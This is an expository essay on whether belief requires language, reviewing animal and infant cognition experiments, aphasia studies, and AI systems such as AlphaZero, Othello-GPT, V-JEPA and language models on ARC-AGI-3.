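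In the most telling experiment, chimpanzees lost their grounds for a choice without gaining any for the alternative. A chimpanzee saw what looked like an apple through blurry glass and chose that box. The experimenter then revealed that the apple was a picture glued to a screen. In the sound version, the chimpanzee heard a rattle, and the experimenter revealed a stone. In comparison trials, the experimenter revealed a clear screen, or a leaf, which could not have made the noise. The twenty-two chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often after the picture or the stone, and it made no difference whether they had seen or heard the clue. Surprise at a new object can't explain this, because every trial revealed something.

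In a fourth study in *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, the animals faced a competitor that chose the other box. They changed their choice more often when they could tell that only the competitor had evidence than when only they had it. This result is weaker, since it would arise by chance about one time in twenty-three.

The *Science* paper concludes that chimpanzees explicitly represent their evidence and reflect on it. Jan Engelmann, one of its authors, voiced the chimpanzee's reasoning for 404 Media, ending with "Now I have to give up that belief." A simpler explanation could also fit the results. A chimpanzee might have a rough estimate of how likely each box is to hold food, and the stone might lower one estimate without the animal considering that it has estimates. Even then, the chimpanzee would have an internal state about where the food is, which can be false, guides its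 reaching and changes with the evidence. By most representationalist standards, that state is a belief. A philosopher who denies this needs Davidson's further premise that a believer must understand that its beliefs could be wrong.

### "Not here, so there"

Experimenters have also tested whether animals can reason by exclusion. In the simplest version, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups and shows the animal that the other is empty. The comparative psychologist Josep Call found in 2004 that some apes then chose the cup with the reward, even when the only clue was that the empty cup made no noise when shaken. It looks as if the ape reasons that the reward is in one of the two cups and isn't in this one, so it must be in the other.

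Shilpa Mody and the developmental psychologist Susan Carey doubted that such behaviour shows a mental "or". In *The Emergence of Reasoning by the Disjunctive Syllogism in Early Childhood* (2016), they pointed out that an animal could succeed just by avoiding the empty cup. It could also think "maybe here" of one cup and "maybe there" of the other, without connecting the two thoughts. On seeing that one cup is empty, it would drop that "maybe" and act on the other. It would be no more certain about the second cup than before, whereas someone who had reasoned with "or" would be.

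They used four cups to tell these possibilities apart. The experimenter hid one sticker in the left-hand pair and another in the right-hand pair, then showed that one cup on the left was empty. The other left-hand cup therefore had to contain a sticker, whereas each cup on the right had only an even chance. A child who merely avoided the empty cup would have no reason to prefer any of the other three. Children of twenty-three months passed the two-cup test, but with four cups, children between three and five preferred the correct cup and two-and-a-half-year-olds did not.

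If this reasoning depended on language, animals should fail the four-cup test too. Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues reported in *Reasoning Through the Disjunctive Syllogism in Monkeys* (2021) that baboons passed it. Carey's doubt remains, since a baboon that tracks how likely each cup is to contain food could raise its estimate for the partner cup without any symbol that means "or". But her question is about the form of the animal's thoughts. An ape that reaches for the second cup because of what it saw in the first may lack "or" and still have a belief about where the food is. So the exclusion tests bear more on which inferences need language than on whether belief does.

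### Do apes know that others can be mistaken?

Davidson's argument also needs the premise that only creatures with a language have the concept of belief. The usual test of that concept is the false-belief test. Apes had repeatedly failed it when they had to answer by choosing food, so researchers turned to a method developed for infants, which records where the viewer looks just before something happens.

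Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans short films in which a man chases somebody in a King Kong suit. King Kong hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches, moves to the other, and then runs away while the man is out of sight. The man comes back and walks up the middle, giving no hint of which haystack he will search. The apes have seen King Kong leave, so they have no reason of their own to expect him in either. If they look at the haystack where the man last saw King Kong, they are apparently predicting where the man will go by mistake.

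Of the forty apes that watched this film, thirty looked at one of the haystacks, and twenty of those looked first at the one the man wrongly believed was correct, which could easily be luck. In a second film, King Kong stole a stone and hid it in one of two boxes. Twenty-two apes looked at a box, and seventeen of them looked first at the predicted one, which is harder to put down to chance. Twenty-nine apes saw both films, and across the two they looked first at the predicted place significantly more often than at the other. The films stopped before the man searched, so the apes couldn't learn from them where he would look.

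An ape could make the same prediction without any idea of belief by following the rule that people search for things where they last saw them. Krupenye and colleagues admitted that every test of this type is open to this explanation. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, tried to exclude it. They gave some apes experience of an opaque cloth barrier, and others experience of one that looked the same from a distance but could be seen through from close up. All the apes then watched a film in which a man went behind such a barrier while King Kong moved the object and took it away. The man did the same things in both groups' films, so an ape could work out whether he had seen the theft only from its own experience of the barrier.

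The apes that knew the barrier was opaque looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the object, while the other group showed no preference. But this comparison included only thirty apes, because the other seventeen looked at neither box. The groups did not differ in where they looked first, which was the main measure in the 2016 study. In the opaque group, seven apes looked first at the predicted box and six at the other. Most of the apes had also taken part in the 2016 study, so the two results are not fully independent.

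Even taken at face value, the experiment doesn't show that apes have a concept of belief. An ape could learn that the barrier blocks a line of sight and apply a rule about where people search when their view was blocked. Kano and colleagues also discuss a proposal by the psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill that infants, and perhaps apes, track "belief-like states". On this account, the ape records where the man last encountered the object, which is usually enough to predict where he will look, but it cannot record what he takes the object to be. It would therefore fail to predict the actions of someone who doesn't realise that two things he has seen are the same thing, so Kano and colleagues recommended testing apes on mistakes of identity.

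Evidence also comes from how apes help people, as well as where they look. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* adapted a test that infants had passed, in which a man struggles to open a box. If he saw somebody move his toy from that box to another, he presumably wants the box itself. If he didn't see the move, he presumably wants the toy, and an ape can help by opening the other box. The apes as a group responded differently in the two cases. They may have understood that the man was mistaken, or only that he hadn't seen the move.

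A defender of Davidson can reasonably say that no one has shown that apes have the concept of belief in his sense. But the experiments make it harder to say that nothing without language comes close to having it. If the minimal account is right, apes keep a record of what another animal has seen, and the record can be out of date. Such a record also looks like a belief held by the ape.

### Toddlers and the failed replications

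The evidence from infants once looked stronger than the evidence from apes. In a 2005 study by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon, fifteen-month-olds saw a toy move from where a woman had left it to a new location without her seeing. The infants looked longer when she reached for the new location than when she reached where she had left the toy. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the infants expected her to act on a false belief. In 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra published the eye-tracking test that Krupenye and colleagues later adapted for apes. Most of the two-year-olds in the 2007 study looked first where a mistaken person would be expected to search.

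*The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reports two failed attempts to repeat that result, one with forty-eight children and one with seventy-eight in a study registered in advance. Two of the original researchers then joined a further attempt with 160 children, which kept as close as possible to the original films. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis and colleagues (2021) found that only about half the children looked where the person was about to act, even when they could have predicted her action without working out what she believed. So the films had failed to make the children predict anything. This removes the earlier evidence that young children grasp false belief, but it is not evidence that they don't. *Implicit Theory of Mind under realistic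 social circumstances measured with mobile eye-tracking* also lists failures to replicate other looking-time studies and interactive tasks.

ManyBabies, a consortium of more than 800 researchers, made new films and began by testing a simpler distinction, between a person who knows where an object is and one who doesn't. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged between eighteen and twenty-seven months. The adults' eye movements distinguished the two cases. The toddlers' eye movements did not differ in the predicted way, although toddlers in pilot studies had correctly anticipated a person's goal. Zimmer, who analyses the result in a doctoral thesis, notes that the toddlers looked at the expected place when the person knew where the object was, and looked there even more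 when the person didn't. She thinks the films' timing or difficulty may explain this.

Larger samples do not show why an infant looks longer at something. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of the consortium's first decade, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out that the infant may be surprised, interested or confused, or may simply like what it sees. Philosophers who cite infant surprise as a case of belief without language are choosing one of these interpretations.

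The replications weaken one objection to Davidson, that infants have a concept of belief before they can talk. They don't show that infants have no beliefs, because an infant could fail to track somebody else's belief and still have many of its own. The two-year-olds were not ideal counterexamples anyway. Cartmill notes that young children, unlike apes, know some language, which may help them think about what others believe.

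Apes have done better than toddlers on related tests, which is a little strange. Kano and colleagues suggest that people may be more prone than apes to keep looking at the last place an object was, and that dramatic films hold an ape's attention. Both explanations are plausible, but the ape results might weaken too if hundreds of animals could take part.

### People who have lost their language

Strokes sometimes destroy most of a person's ability to produce and understand sentences, a condition called severe or global aphasia. If thinking were a kind of inner speech, these patients should be unable to think.

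Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three such men in *Agrammatic but Numerate* (2005). The men could not reliably tell from a sentence whether a man had killed a lion or a lion had killed a man. Yet they could subtract a larger number from a smaller one and a smaller from a larger, which similarly depends on the order of the numerals. They could also solve sums with brackets, which have to be done in the right order. Varley and Michael Siegal had earlier described a man with severe aphasia who could still reason about causes and passed tests of whether another person had a false belief.

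Calculation is a slightly awkward counterexample to the claim that belief requires language, because numerals are symbols with rules for combining them. Causal reasoning is a better one because it needs no notation.

*Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather Than Thought* (2024), a review by Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, combines cases like these with evidence from brain imaging. Researchers first find a person's language areas, which lie mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read strings of made-up words. They then test how these areas respond during other tasks. The language areas respond strongly to spoken and written sentences, but little or not at all when the person does sums, solves logic problems or thinks about what someone else has in mind. Those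 tasks rely mostly on other brain networks. Fedorenko and colleagues also cite people with the opposite pattern, whose language is largely intact although their reasoning is impaired.

This is good evidence that adults can have a thought without putting it into words. It is weaker evidence that they could have had the thought without ever learning a language, because Varley's patients spoke normally for decades before their strokes. Davidson could say that they acquired the concept of error and a large network of beliefs by talking to people, and that the damage took away their means of expression but left the network in place. Low activity in the brain's language area does not refute him either, because he was arguing about what a creature must be capable of to count as a believer, not about which part of its brain is active when it believes something.

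A closer test would be a person who had never had a language. Some deaf children born to hearing parents come close, because they can't hear speech and nobody around them signs. Fedorenko and colleagues cite them as evidence that people can develop complex thought without a conventional language, while acknowledging that the deprivation does lasting harm. But these children usually invent gestures to communicate with their families, and a determined defender of the necessity claim could count those gestures as the beginnings of a language.

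### The thermostat

Machines can avoid this difficulty, since their designers know exactly what went into them. The oldest and least convincing example is the thermostat. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed that a thermostat has three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He conceded that nobody needs to talk about beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he chose it because in such a simple case one can see exactly what attributing a belief involves. He thought attributing beliefs would be indispensable for more complicated machines.

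The philosopher John Searle thought McCarthy had refuted himself. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't. In his view, a theory that says a thermostat has beliefs in the same sense as a person fails to explain the distinction it was supposed to explain. Searle added that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious, and that a thermostat's states can't be any of these.

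Searle's list shows how little a thermostat has in common with a human believer, but nothing on it obviously requires words. A dog, for example, might be more or less sure that there is a cat in the tree. His starting point settles only the clear cases and gives no guidance about a machine that is much more complicated than a thermostat but still very unlike a person.

In *True Believers*, Dennett responded to the example of the thermostat by asking what would make its states about temperature. The same switch could work in a different device, where its two positions tracked the water level in a tank. As an engineer adds ways for the thermostat to detect and change the room's temperature, the device would fit into fewer other situations, so it makes more sense to say that its states are about this room and its warmth. Dennett saw no particular point in this series at which real representation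 begins.

His suggestion is one way to compare machines. Another is to check whether their states meet the conditions for representation, which are carrying information, being used and being capable of error. A thermostat meets these conditions minimally if we define error by its owner's purposes.

### Networks that play games

AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It started with only the rules and received no text. Given a position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Rothschild (2025) notes in *Language and Thought* that AlphaZero also relies on a conventional search procedure, which works through possible continuations of the game.

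AlphaZero's internal states carry a good deal of information about the chess position. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues trained simple statistical models, called probes, to recover facts about a position from the network's activity. Many concepts used by human players, such as the balance of material and threats against the king, became recoverable as AlphaZero trained.

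A network may not use all the information that researchers can read from it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues tested for such use in Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero. They ran its network without the search procedure, on positions with a clear best line of play. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Altering the activity at the square where a future move would land impaired the network's choice of its present move much more than altering the activity at other squares. So the network was using information about future moves to choose its present one.

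Such a network can also be badly wrong. Tony Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program of the same general type. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games, mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chances stayed high until just before it lost the stones. This is hard to describe without saying that the program took its stones to be safe when they were not.

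An interpretationist has reason to count the program's representations as beliefs, because they help predict its moves, including its blunders. These beliefs would also serve a goal, since the program selects moves that raise its chance of winning. But all its representations concern one kind of board, and it cannot use what it has learned about surrounded stones to think about anything else. Those who require beliefs to be available for all sorts of reasoning would see this as a serious lack.

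### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2023) describes Othello-GPT, a network built like a language model but trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data contained no picture of the board and no statement of the rules. The network's only task was to predict the next move, and after training on millions of randomly generated games, it almost always predicted a legal one.

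A network might predict legal moves in Othello by memorising which moves tend to follow which. Li and colleagues looked instead for a record of the board, and found that probes could read the state of each square from the network's activity. Later work by Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that simple probes had at first done badly because the network recorded squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the other player, rather than as black or white.

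In the key experiment, which Millière and Buckner describe, researchers altered this record by changing the network's activity so that a square appeared to hold a disc of the other colour. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal in the actual game. This shows that the record carries information the network uses. If training selected the record for keeping track of the board, it can also be false in a clear sense, as it was when the researchers altered it. Millière and Buckner also describe a way to look for natural errors. When a network makes a mistake, a researcher can check whether the relevant state has the wrong value and whether correcting that value corrects the output.

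Other research that Millière and Buckner review suggests that the network uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than applying the rules of Othello to a tidy internal board. On this account, the network has many local rules, each of which covers only certain moves and arrangements of discs. Some of the rules conflict, and the network adds up their results to get an answer that is usually right. There is also no evidence that it tries out sequences of future moves on its internal board.

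How much this untidiness matters depends on the account of belief. People also rely on rough rules that sometimes conflict, so untidiness alone does not rule out representations in the network. But it makes it doubtful that the network has one stable state with the content "this square is black" that it would use however the situation required. The network also has nothing to gain from being right, since it does not try to win, and much of its training consisted of random legal play. It represents the board but has very little of the rest of what people normally mean by belief, such as wanting something and acting to get it.

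Othello-GPT did learn from strings of symbols, but these count as a language only in a sense broad enough to include a list of the keys somebody pressed on a piano. The "vocabulary" is sixty squares, and the strings record moves without asserting anything.

### Networks trained on video

Even that objection does not apply to V-JEPA, a Meta system trained to predict the missing parts of partly hidden videos. It predicted a more abstract summary of those parts, which it had also learned to produce, rather than their pixels. Quentin Garrido and colleagues, in *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (2025), tested it the way psychologists test infants. They showed it pairs of clips, one of a possible event and one of an impossible event, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and measured how far each clip departed from the network's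 predictions. On one standard set of clips, the impossible event produced the larger error 98 per cent of the time. Networks that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

On other sets of clips, V-JEPA was right only about two-thirds of the time or less, and it had particular trouble when objects affected one another. On *IntPhys 2*, a harder test that Meta researchers published later in 2025, most video systems of the time scored close to chance, while people got nearly everything right. The network's grasp of objects was therefore patchy, but it had learned about something outside any notation, and had done so without any text.

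The network's predictions carry information about what is likely to happen next, and they can be wrong. The original system made little use of them. The experimenters turned its errors into a measure of "surprise", but the network took no action when an object vanished. A successor, V-JEPA 2, comes closer to using its predictions. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on about sixty hours of recordings of robot arms. It could then control an arm in an unfamiliar laboratory by predicting the results of possible movements and choosing the one that would bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. When such a system moves the arm toward a cup, its prediction about the cup does part of what a belief does in a dog.

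### What a defender of the necessity claim can still say

Davidson answered the argument from useful prediction in "Rational Animals". He imagined an observer who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and explains a missile's path by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes that turning left will help. Davidson said the observer is wrong even if he has no better explanation. People who attribute beliefs to dogs or AlphaZero may be making the same mistake.

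The comparison works better for the missile than for the chimpanzee. An engineer can replace the missile's "beliefs" with a short account of a heat sensor and some fins that predicts everything the missile does. Nobody can do that for an animal that follows a rattle, gives up its choice when it sees a stone and considers how much its competitor knows. Any explanation that covers all of this behavior will probably include a state that represents where the food is. AlphaZero's engineers know how every part of it works, but they can rarely use that knowledge to predict which move it will play.

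A more promising defence accepts that these systems have representations but denies that the representations are beliefs. Psychologists say that the visual system represents edges and shadows, but few would say that a person believes anything about the edges on her retina. The philosopher Stephen Stich called such states subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief, because they are cut off from most of a person's other thoughts and she can't use them when she reasons about something else. Othello-GPT's record of the board looks like a state of this kind, and perhaps so do many of the states in a video network.

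This defence makes the necessity claim harder to keep, because being available for many kinds of reasoning is different from being expressible in words. A chimpanzee that combines what it has seen and heard with what its competitor seems to know has joined information from several sources. To deny that the chimpanzee has beliefs, a defender of the claim must show that only language can join thoughts as widely as belief requires. Rothschild argues that, so far, only artificial systems trained on language reason well across many subjects. That would support a claim about the breadth of thought, but a creature can have beliefs about only a few subjects.

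A defender of the necessity claim can also return to Davidson's requirement that a believer understand the difference between truth and error. None of the machines described here meets it, and the evidence that apes do is uncertain. Norman Malcolm, whose story of the dog and the cat began that argument, took a milder view. He accepted that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak, but denied that it *has the thought* that the cat is in the oak, because having a thought in that sense means being able to put it into words. If "belief" means only what Malcolm called having a thought, the necessity claim holds, but it no longer conflicts with what most people mean when they say that a dog believes its dinner is in the kitchen.

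## What language adds to thought

In *How to Change Your Mind* (1978), Dennett drew a distinction close to Malcolm's, between beliefs and opinions, adapting an idea from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa. Beliefs in his sense come in degrees, guide behavior and need no words, so dogs have them too. An opinion is a sentence that someone has accepted as true, as when a juror settles on "He did it" after days of doubt. A person's opinions and beliefs can conflict. For example, a nervous passenger may hold the opinion that flying is safer than driving and still grip the armrest. A dog that finds its bowl empty stops expecting food, but it hasn't changed its mind in Dennett's sense, because it never accepted a sentence that it now rejects.

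On this view, language adds a new kind of state, opinion, to one that animals already have. That doesn't explain why having opinions would improve thinking, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about the explanation.

### Words as things to think about

In *Learning and Labeling* (1993), Dennett suggested that a label is itself a new object. The mind can look for patterns among labels and associate them with one another, just as it does with the things they stand for. The philosopher Andy Clark developed this idea in *Magic Words* (1998), and some of his best evidence comes from chimpanzees.

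A chimpanzee can easily learn to match one cup with another, but it has much more difficulty seeing that a pair of cups is like a pair of shoes in that each pair contains two of the same thing. In 1997 Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen reported that chimpanzees could do this if they had first learned to use one plastic token for "same" and another for "different". On Clark's explanation, each pair calls the "same" token to mind, so the animal only has to notice that the tokens match.

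Boysen had a chimpanzee called Sheba point to one of two dishes of sweets, then gave the dish she chose to another chimpanzee. Sheba kept pointing to the larger amount and so kept losing it. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals that Sheba had already learned, Sheba pointed to the smaller number. With numerals, she could compare the amounts without seeing the sweets.

Both experiments show that symbols can help a thinker, but a few tokens and numerals are far simpler than a language. Crows and baboons have since solved comparisons of pairs without tokens, although the baboons needed thousands of trials. Rothschild also doubts that labels must be words, since he sees no reason other representations couldn't do the same job. Still, sentences have a practical advantage over most alternatives, because someone who writes out an argument can return to it the next day and find the step that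 doesn't follow. Charles Darwin compared a long train of thought without words to a long calculation without figures.

### Joining what separate systems know

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks that infants and animals have separate mental systems for things such as objects, places and numbers, and that sentences let people combine what these systems know. In 1994 she and Linda Hermer tested this in a rectangular room with one blue wall. They hid a toy in a corner, turned a toddler round with eyes covered until the child was disoriented, and then let the child search. The shape of the room narrows the search to two opposite corners, for instance those with a long wall on the left and a short one on the right. The blue wall shows which of the two is correct. Toddlers searched both corners about equally, as rats had done in similar experiments, whereas adults used the blue wall.

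Adults can describe an object's hiding place to themselves as "left of the blue wall". In a 1999 study, disoriented adults who had to repeat a recorded passage aloud while looking for the object searched like toddlers, relying on the room's shape and ignoring the wall's color. Adults who clapped along to a rhythm while searching also used the wall's color.

In *The Cognitive Functions of Language* (2002), the philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed that language combines information from the brain's specialised systems. People can talk about anything they perceive, so he argued that the language system must receive information from all of these systems. It can therefore put the shape of a room and the colour of a wall into one sentence. When the person hears this sentence in inner speech, the systems that normally interpret other people's speech take it in and make the combined information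 available to the rest of the mind.

Later experiments weakened the evidence for this. Toddlers do use a coloured wall if the room is larger, and so do fish, chicks and monkeys in some versions of the task. In 2008 Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe found that adults could use the wall while repeating speech if they had clearer instructions. So the two kinds of information can be joined without language, though language may still make this easier. Jennie Pyers and colleagues (2010) tested deaf adults in Nicaragua, where a new sign language has developed since the 1970s. Those who had learned it before it had consistent ways to express left and right found hidden objects less reliably than younger people who had learned the later version.

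### Thoughts about thoughts

José Luis Bermúdez, in *Thinking Without Words* (2003), grants that animals have beliefs but denies that they can think about those beliefs. To ask whether a thought is true, or what follows from it, a thinker must hold it in mind and examine it. Bermúdez argues that this requires a sentence of a public language, because the thought must take a form that the thinker can attend to and that makes its logical structure plain. She can attend to a mental image or a map, but neither shows which conclusions follow from it. A sentence in Fodor's language of thought would have the right structure, but nobody is aware of such sentences.

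If Bermúdez is right, only language users can check their own beliefs, attribute beliefs to others or reason with a real "if" or "or". Animals may have simpler substitutes. A gazelle could treat a lion's presence and absence as incompatible without having anything that means "not".

Bermúdez's argument relies on the doubtful claim that thinking about a thought requires awareness of the form it takes. An ape might represent where a man takes the food to be without examining any sentence, just as people see a chair without examining the images on their retinas. The man with severe aphasia who passed false-belief tests is also hard for Bermúdez to explain, and so are the chimpanzees that gave up a choice when the evidence for it was undermined, if they were really reflecting on their evidence. Bermúdez is most convincing about slow, deliberate checking. Someone working out whether "all opponents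 of the war were pacifists" follows from what she already accepts will find it easier with the sentences in front of her.

### Number words

Exact numbers above three are the clearest case of thoughts that depend on symbols. Infants and many animals can keep track of one, two or three objects exactly. Beyond that they estimate, so they may distinguish eight from sixteen but not eight from nine. Susan Carey argues that counting words take children further. Children first learn "one, two, three, four, five" as a string of sounds. Over many months they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". They then realise that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before it, and so can think of exactly seven.

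The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Michael Frank and colleagues (2008) set out a row of spools of thread and asked Pirahã adults to put down the same number of balloons. They were nearly always right while they could see the spools, even with eight or ten. When the experimenters hid the spools before the adults responded, the answers became approximate. English speakers make similar mistakes when repeating speech keeps them from counting. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words are a technology for remembering exact quantities and comparing them across time and place.

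The Pirahã speak a complete language, but it has no words for exact numbers. People had to invent such words and pass them on. So having a language does not by itself bring all the benefits that people get from theirs.

### Rothschild's argument from AI

People and apes have so many other abilities that it is hard to tell how much of their thinking is due to symbols. Rothschild proposes to learn from machines instead, since engineers have built neural networks both with and without language. His argument has three steps:

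1. Only AI systems trained extensively on natural language reason well across many domains.
2. The best explanation is that language describes a situation compactly, keeping what matters for drawing conclusions and leaving out the rest.
3. So language may make general reasoning easier for human minds too.

General reasoning combines several domains in one inference. A domain is a subject such as number, location, physical causes or what other agents want. Rothschild asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would move toward the low side and might fall off unless friction or an obstacle stopped it. To show that this is more than skill with words, he imagined a fluent idiot, who speaks perfect English but can't reason about anything. Asked why American states have different birds as mascots, the idiot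 replies that birds build nests in many states. Language models could have turned out to be fluent without being able to reason, but they didn't.

Rothschild's explanation depends on how little data a sentence needs. Suppose a thief takes his bicycle from outside his office. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" has 28 characters, including spaces, which makes 224 bits at eight bits each (Rothschild gives about 192). Fifteen seconds of poor-quality video, at 100 kilobytes a second, takes 1.5 million bytes, or 12 million bits, more than fifty thousand times as much. The sentence reports only the theft, while the video also shows the thief's coat, the wall and the weather. A system that has to work out what happens next from the video must first find the theft among these details.

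Prediction is easier for the same reason. A language model chooses the next token from a list of perhaps a hundred thousand, while the number of possible next frames in a video is astronomically large. Rothschild adds that predictability matters more than the number of options, and text is also predictable, because language is full of regularities.

Language is compact, covers nearly everything people care about, and already has words for many of the distinctions that are useful for inference. Other notations are also compact but cover less. Chess notation, for example, can only describe chess. Large neural networks can represent almost anything, but a network that learns from raw video has to discover which features matter.

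The sentence in the bicycle example is short only because its reader already knows what bicycles are, why people lock them and how an owner will feel. A language model has to learn all this too, from trillions of other words. So the compactness of a single sentence can't be the whole explanation.

Rothschild, writing when GPT-4 was still a leading model, listed logic, mathematics and long arguments among the weak points of language models. These are no longer weak points. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with the language model Claude.

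### The results that would refute him

Rothschild said he would be proved wrong by a video system, trained without language, that continued scenes in ways that showed a good grasp of causes, numbers and what agents are trying to do. A game-playing system without language that learned new games as fast as people do would also prove him wrong. In 2025 he noted that no AI system of any kind learned new games that fast.

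By late 2026 some AI systems could work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability with a set of puzzle games. The score for a level is the square of the ratio of a good human player's actions to the system's, so a system that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets one per cent (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). When the games came out in March, people scored 100 per cent and the best AI systems 0.26 per cent, according to ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the test. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model had used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

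GPT-6 Astra is a language model, so this result fits Rothschild's view that the systems with general abilities are the ones trained on language. Many of the successful players also wrote a great deal as they played. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the hypotheses it had ruled out. In *Twin* (2026), a strong model scored 7.8 per cent when it simply played, 61.1 per cent when it could write and run programs, and 93.3 per cent when it also wrote and tested a program that imitated the game. Clark would expect something like this, although a program does more than a sentence because a computer can run it.

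Systems without language have done less well. The best AI player in a small 2025 preview of the games was StochasticGoose, an image-processing network that learned by trial and error. It scored 12.58 per cent, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). A year later, ARC Prize (2026) gave its first awards for openly published players. All three winners ran on models trained with text, including one that the foundation called a "spiritual successor" to StochasticGoose.

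In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared both sorts of system with thirty-two people on a different set of simple video games, counting the steps each player took to win a level for the first time. Language models that reason in writing came close to the human pattern, while two networks that learned each game by trial and error needed orders of magnitude more experience. However, people saw coloured squares on a screen, while the language models received a text list of objects and their positions, along with general hints about such games. The language models therefore did not have to do all the work of picking out what matters, which Rothschild thinks language does.

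*DiG-bench* (2026) suggests that this help is substantial. It rewrote five ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. In that form, people lost their usual advantage over AI models, with the median person taking 23 steps per level and Gemini 3.1 Pro taking 24.

In the study by Botos and colleagues, EMPA, a program with no training on text, won 64 per cent of its levels. The best language model won 65 per cent and people won 75 per cent, and EMPA's learning speed was also fairly close to theirs. EMPA keeps a set of hypotheses about the rules and revises their probabilities as it plays. Its designers supplied the vocabulary for these hypotheses, including terms for what kills the player and what can be pushed. It works only for games of this kind, so it isn't the general learner that Rothschild had in mind. But its results suggest that the benefit comes from a compact description in the right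 terms, whether or not those terms belong to a natural language.

An earlier system, AdA, is closer to a counterexample. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how it learned by trial and error in a vast range of computer-generated 3D games and could then pick up new ones about as fast as people. But all its games came from the same generator and had the same sorts of objects and rules. Nobody has shown that it could learn a board game or a driving game.

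The video test also remains unmet. The most capable video models of 2026 take written instructions, so they can't serve as examples of reasoning without language. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues found in *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) that Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5 improved on many visual tasks when given worked examples, though less consistently on reasoning tasks. One of their tasks shows a limit of language. The prompt stated exactly how to scramble a picture's colours, but Gemini did no better than if it had left the picture unchanged. A single example reduced its errors in 31 of 32 prompt formats.

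Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, recovered information about physical events from the internal activity of systems trained on video alone, such as V-JEPA, but found no single, uniform grasp of physics. Language doesn't guarantee a uniform grasp either. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, trained models that handle both images and text on one simple physical task and found that they did not reliably do better on closely related ones.

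Rothschild's first premise has held up, but the comparison behind it is unfair. Companies have spent far more on language models than on any alternative, and the models' training data consists of things that people thought worth writing down. No one has trained two equally large systems on equally useful information, one with language and one without.

### Answering with and without written steps

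A cleaner comparison keeps the model the same and changes only whether it writes anything before it answers. Jason Wei and colleagues did this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), using Google's PaLM model and school-level arithmetic problems. Every prompt began with a few solved examples. When the examples gave only the answers, PaLM solved about 18 per cent of the problems. When they also showed the working, PaLM wrote out its own working and solved about 57 per cent.

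Wei and colleagues also tested simpler explanations. The gain disappeared when the model wrote its working after the answer, so the working wasn't just a reminder of relevant facts. It also disappeared when the model wrote a row of dots instead, so extra length alone was not enough.

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024), by Zayne Sprague and colleagues, pooled results from more than a hundred papers and tested fourteen language models. Writing out reasoning steps helped a lot with mathematics and formal logic but rarely helped much with other tasks. On an exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, it made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign. So a language model's ability to reason about many subjects can't depend mainly on writing its thoughts down. These tests came before most of the models trained specifically to reason at length, which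 may benefit on a wider range of tasks.

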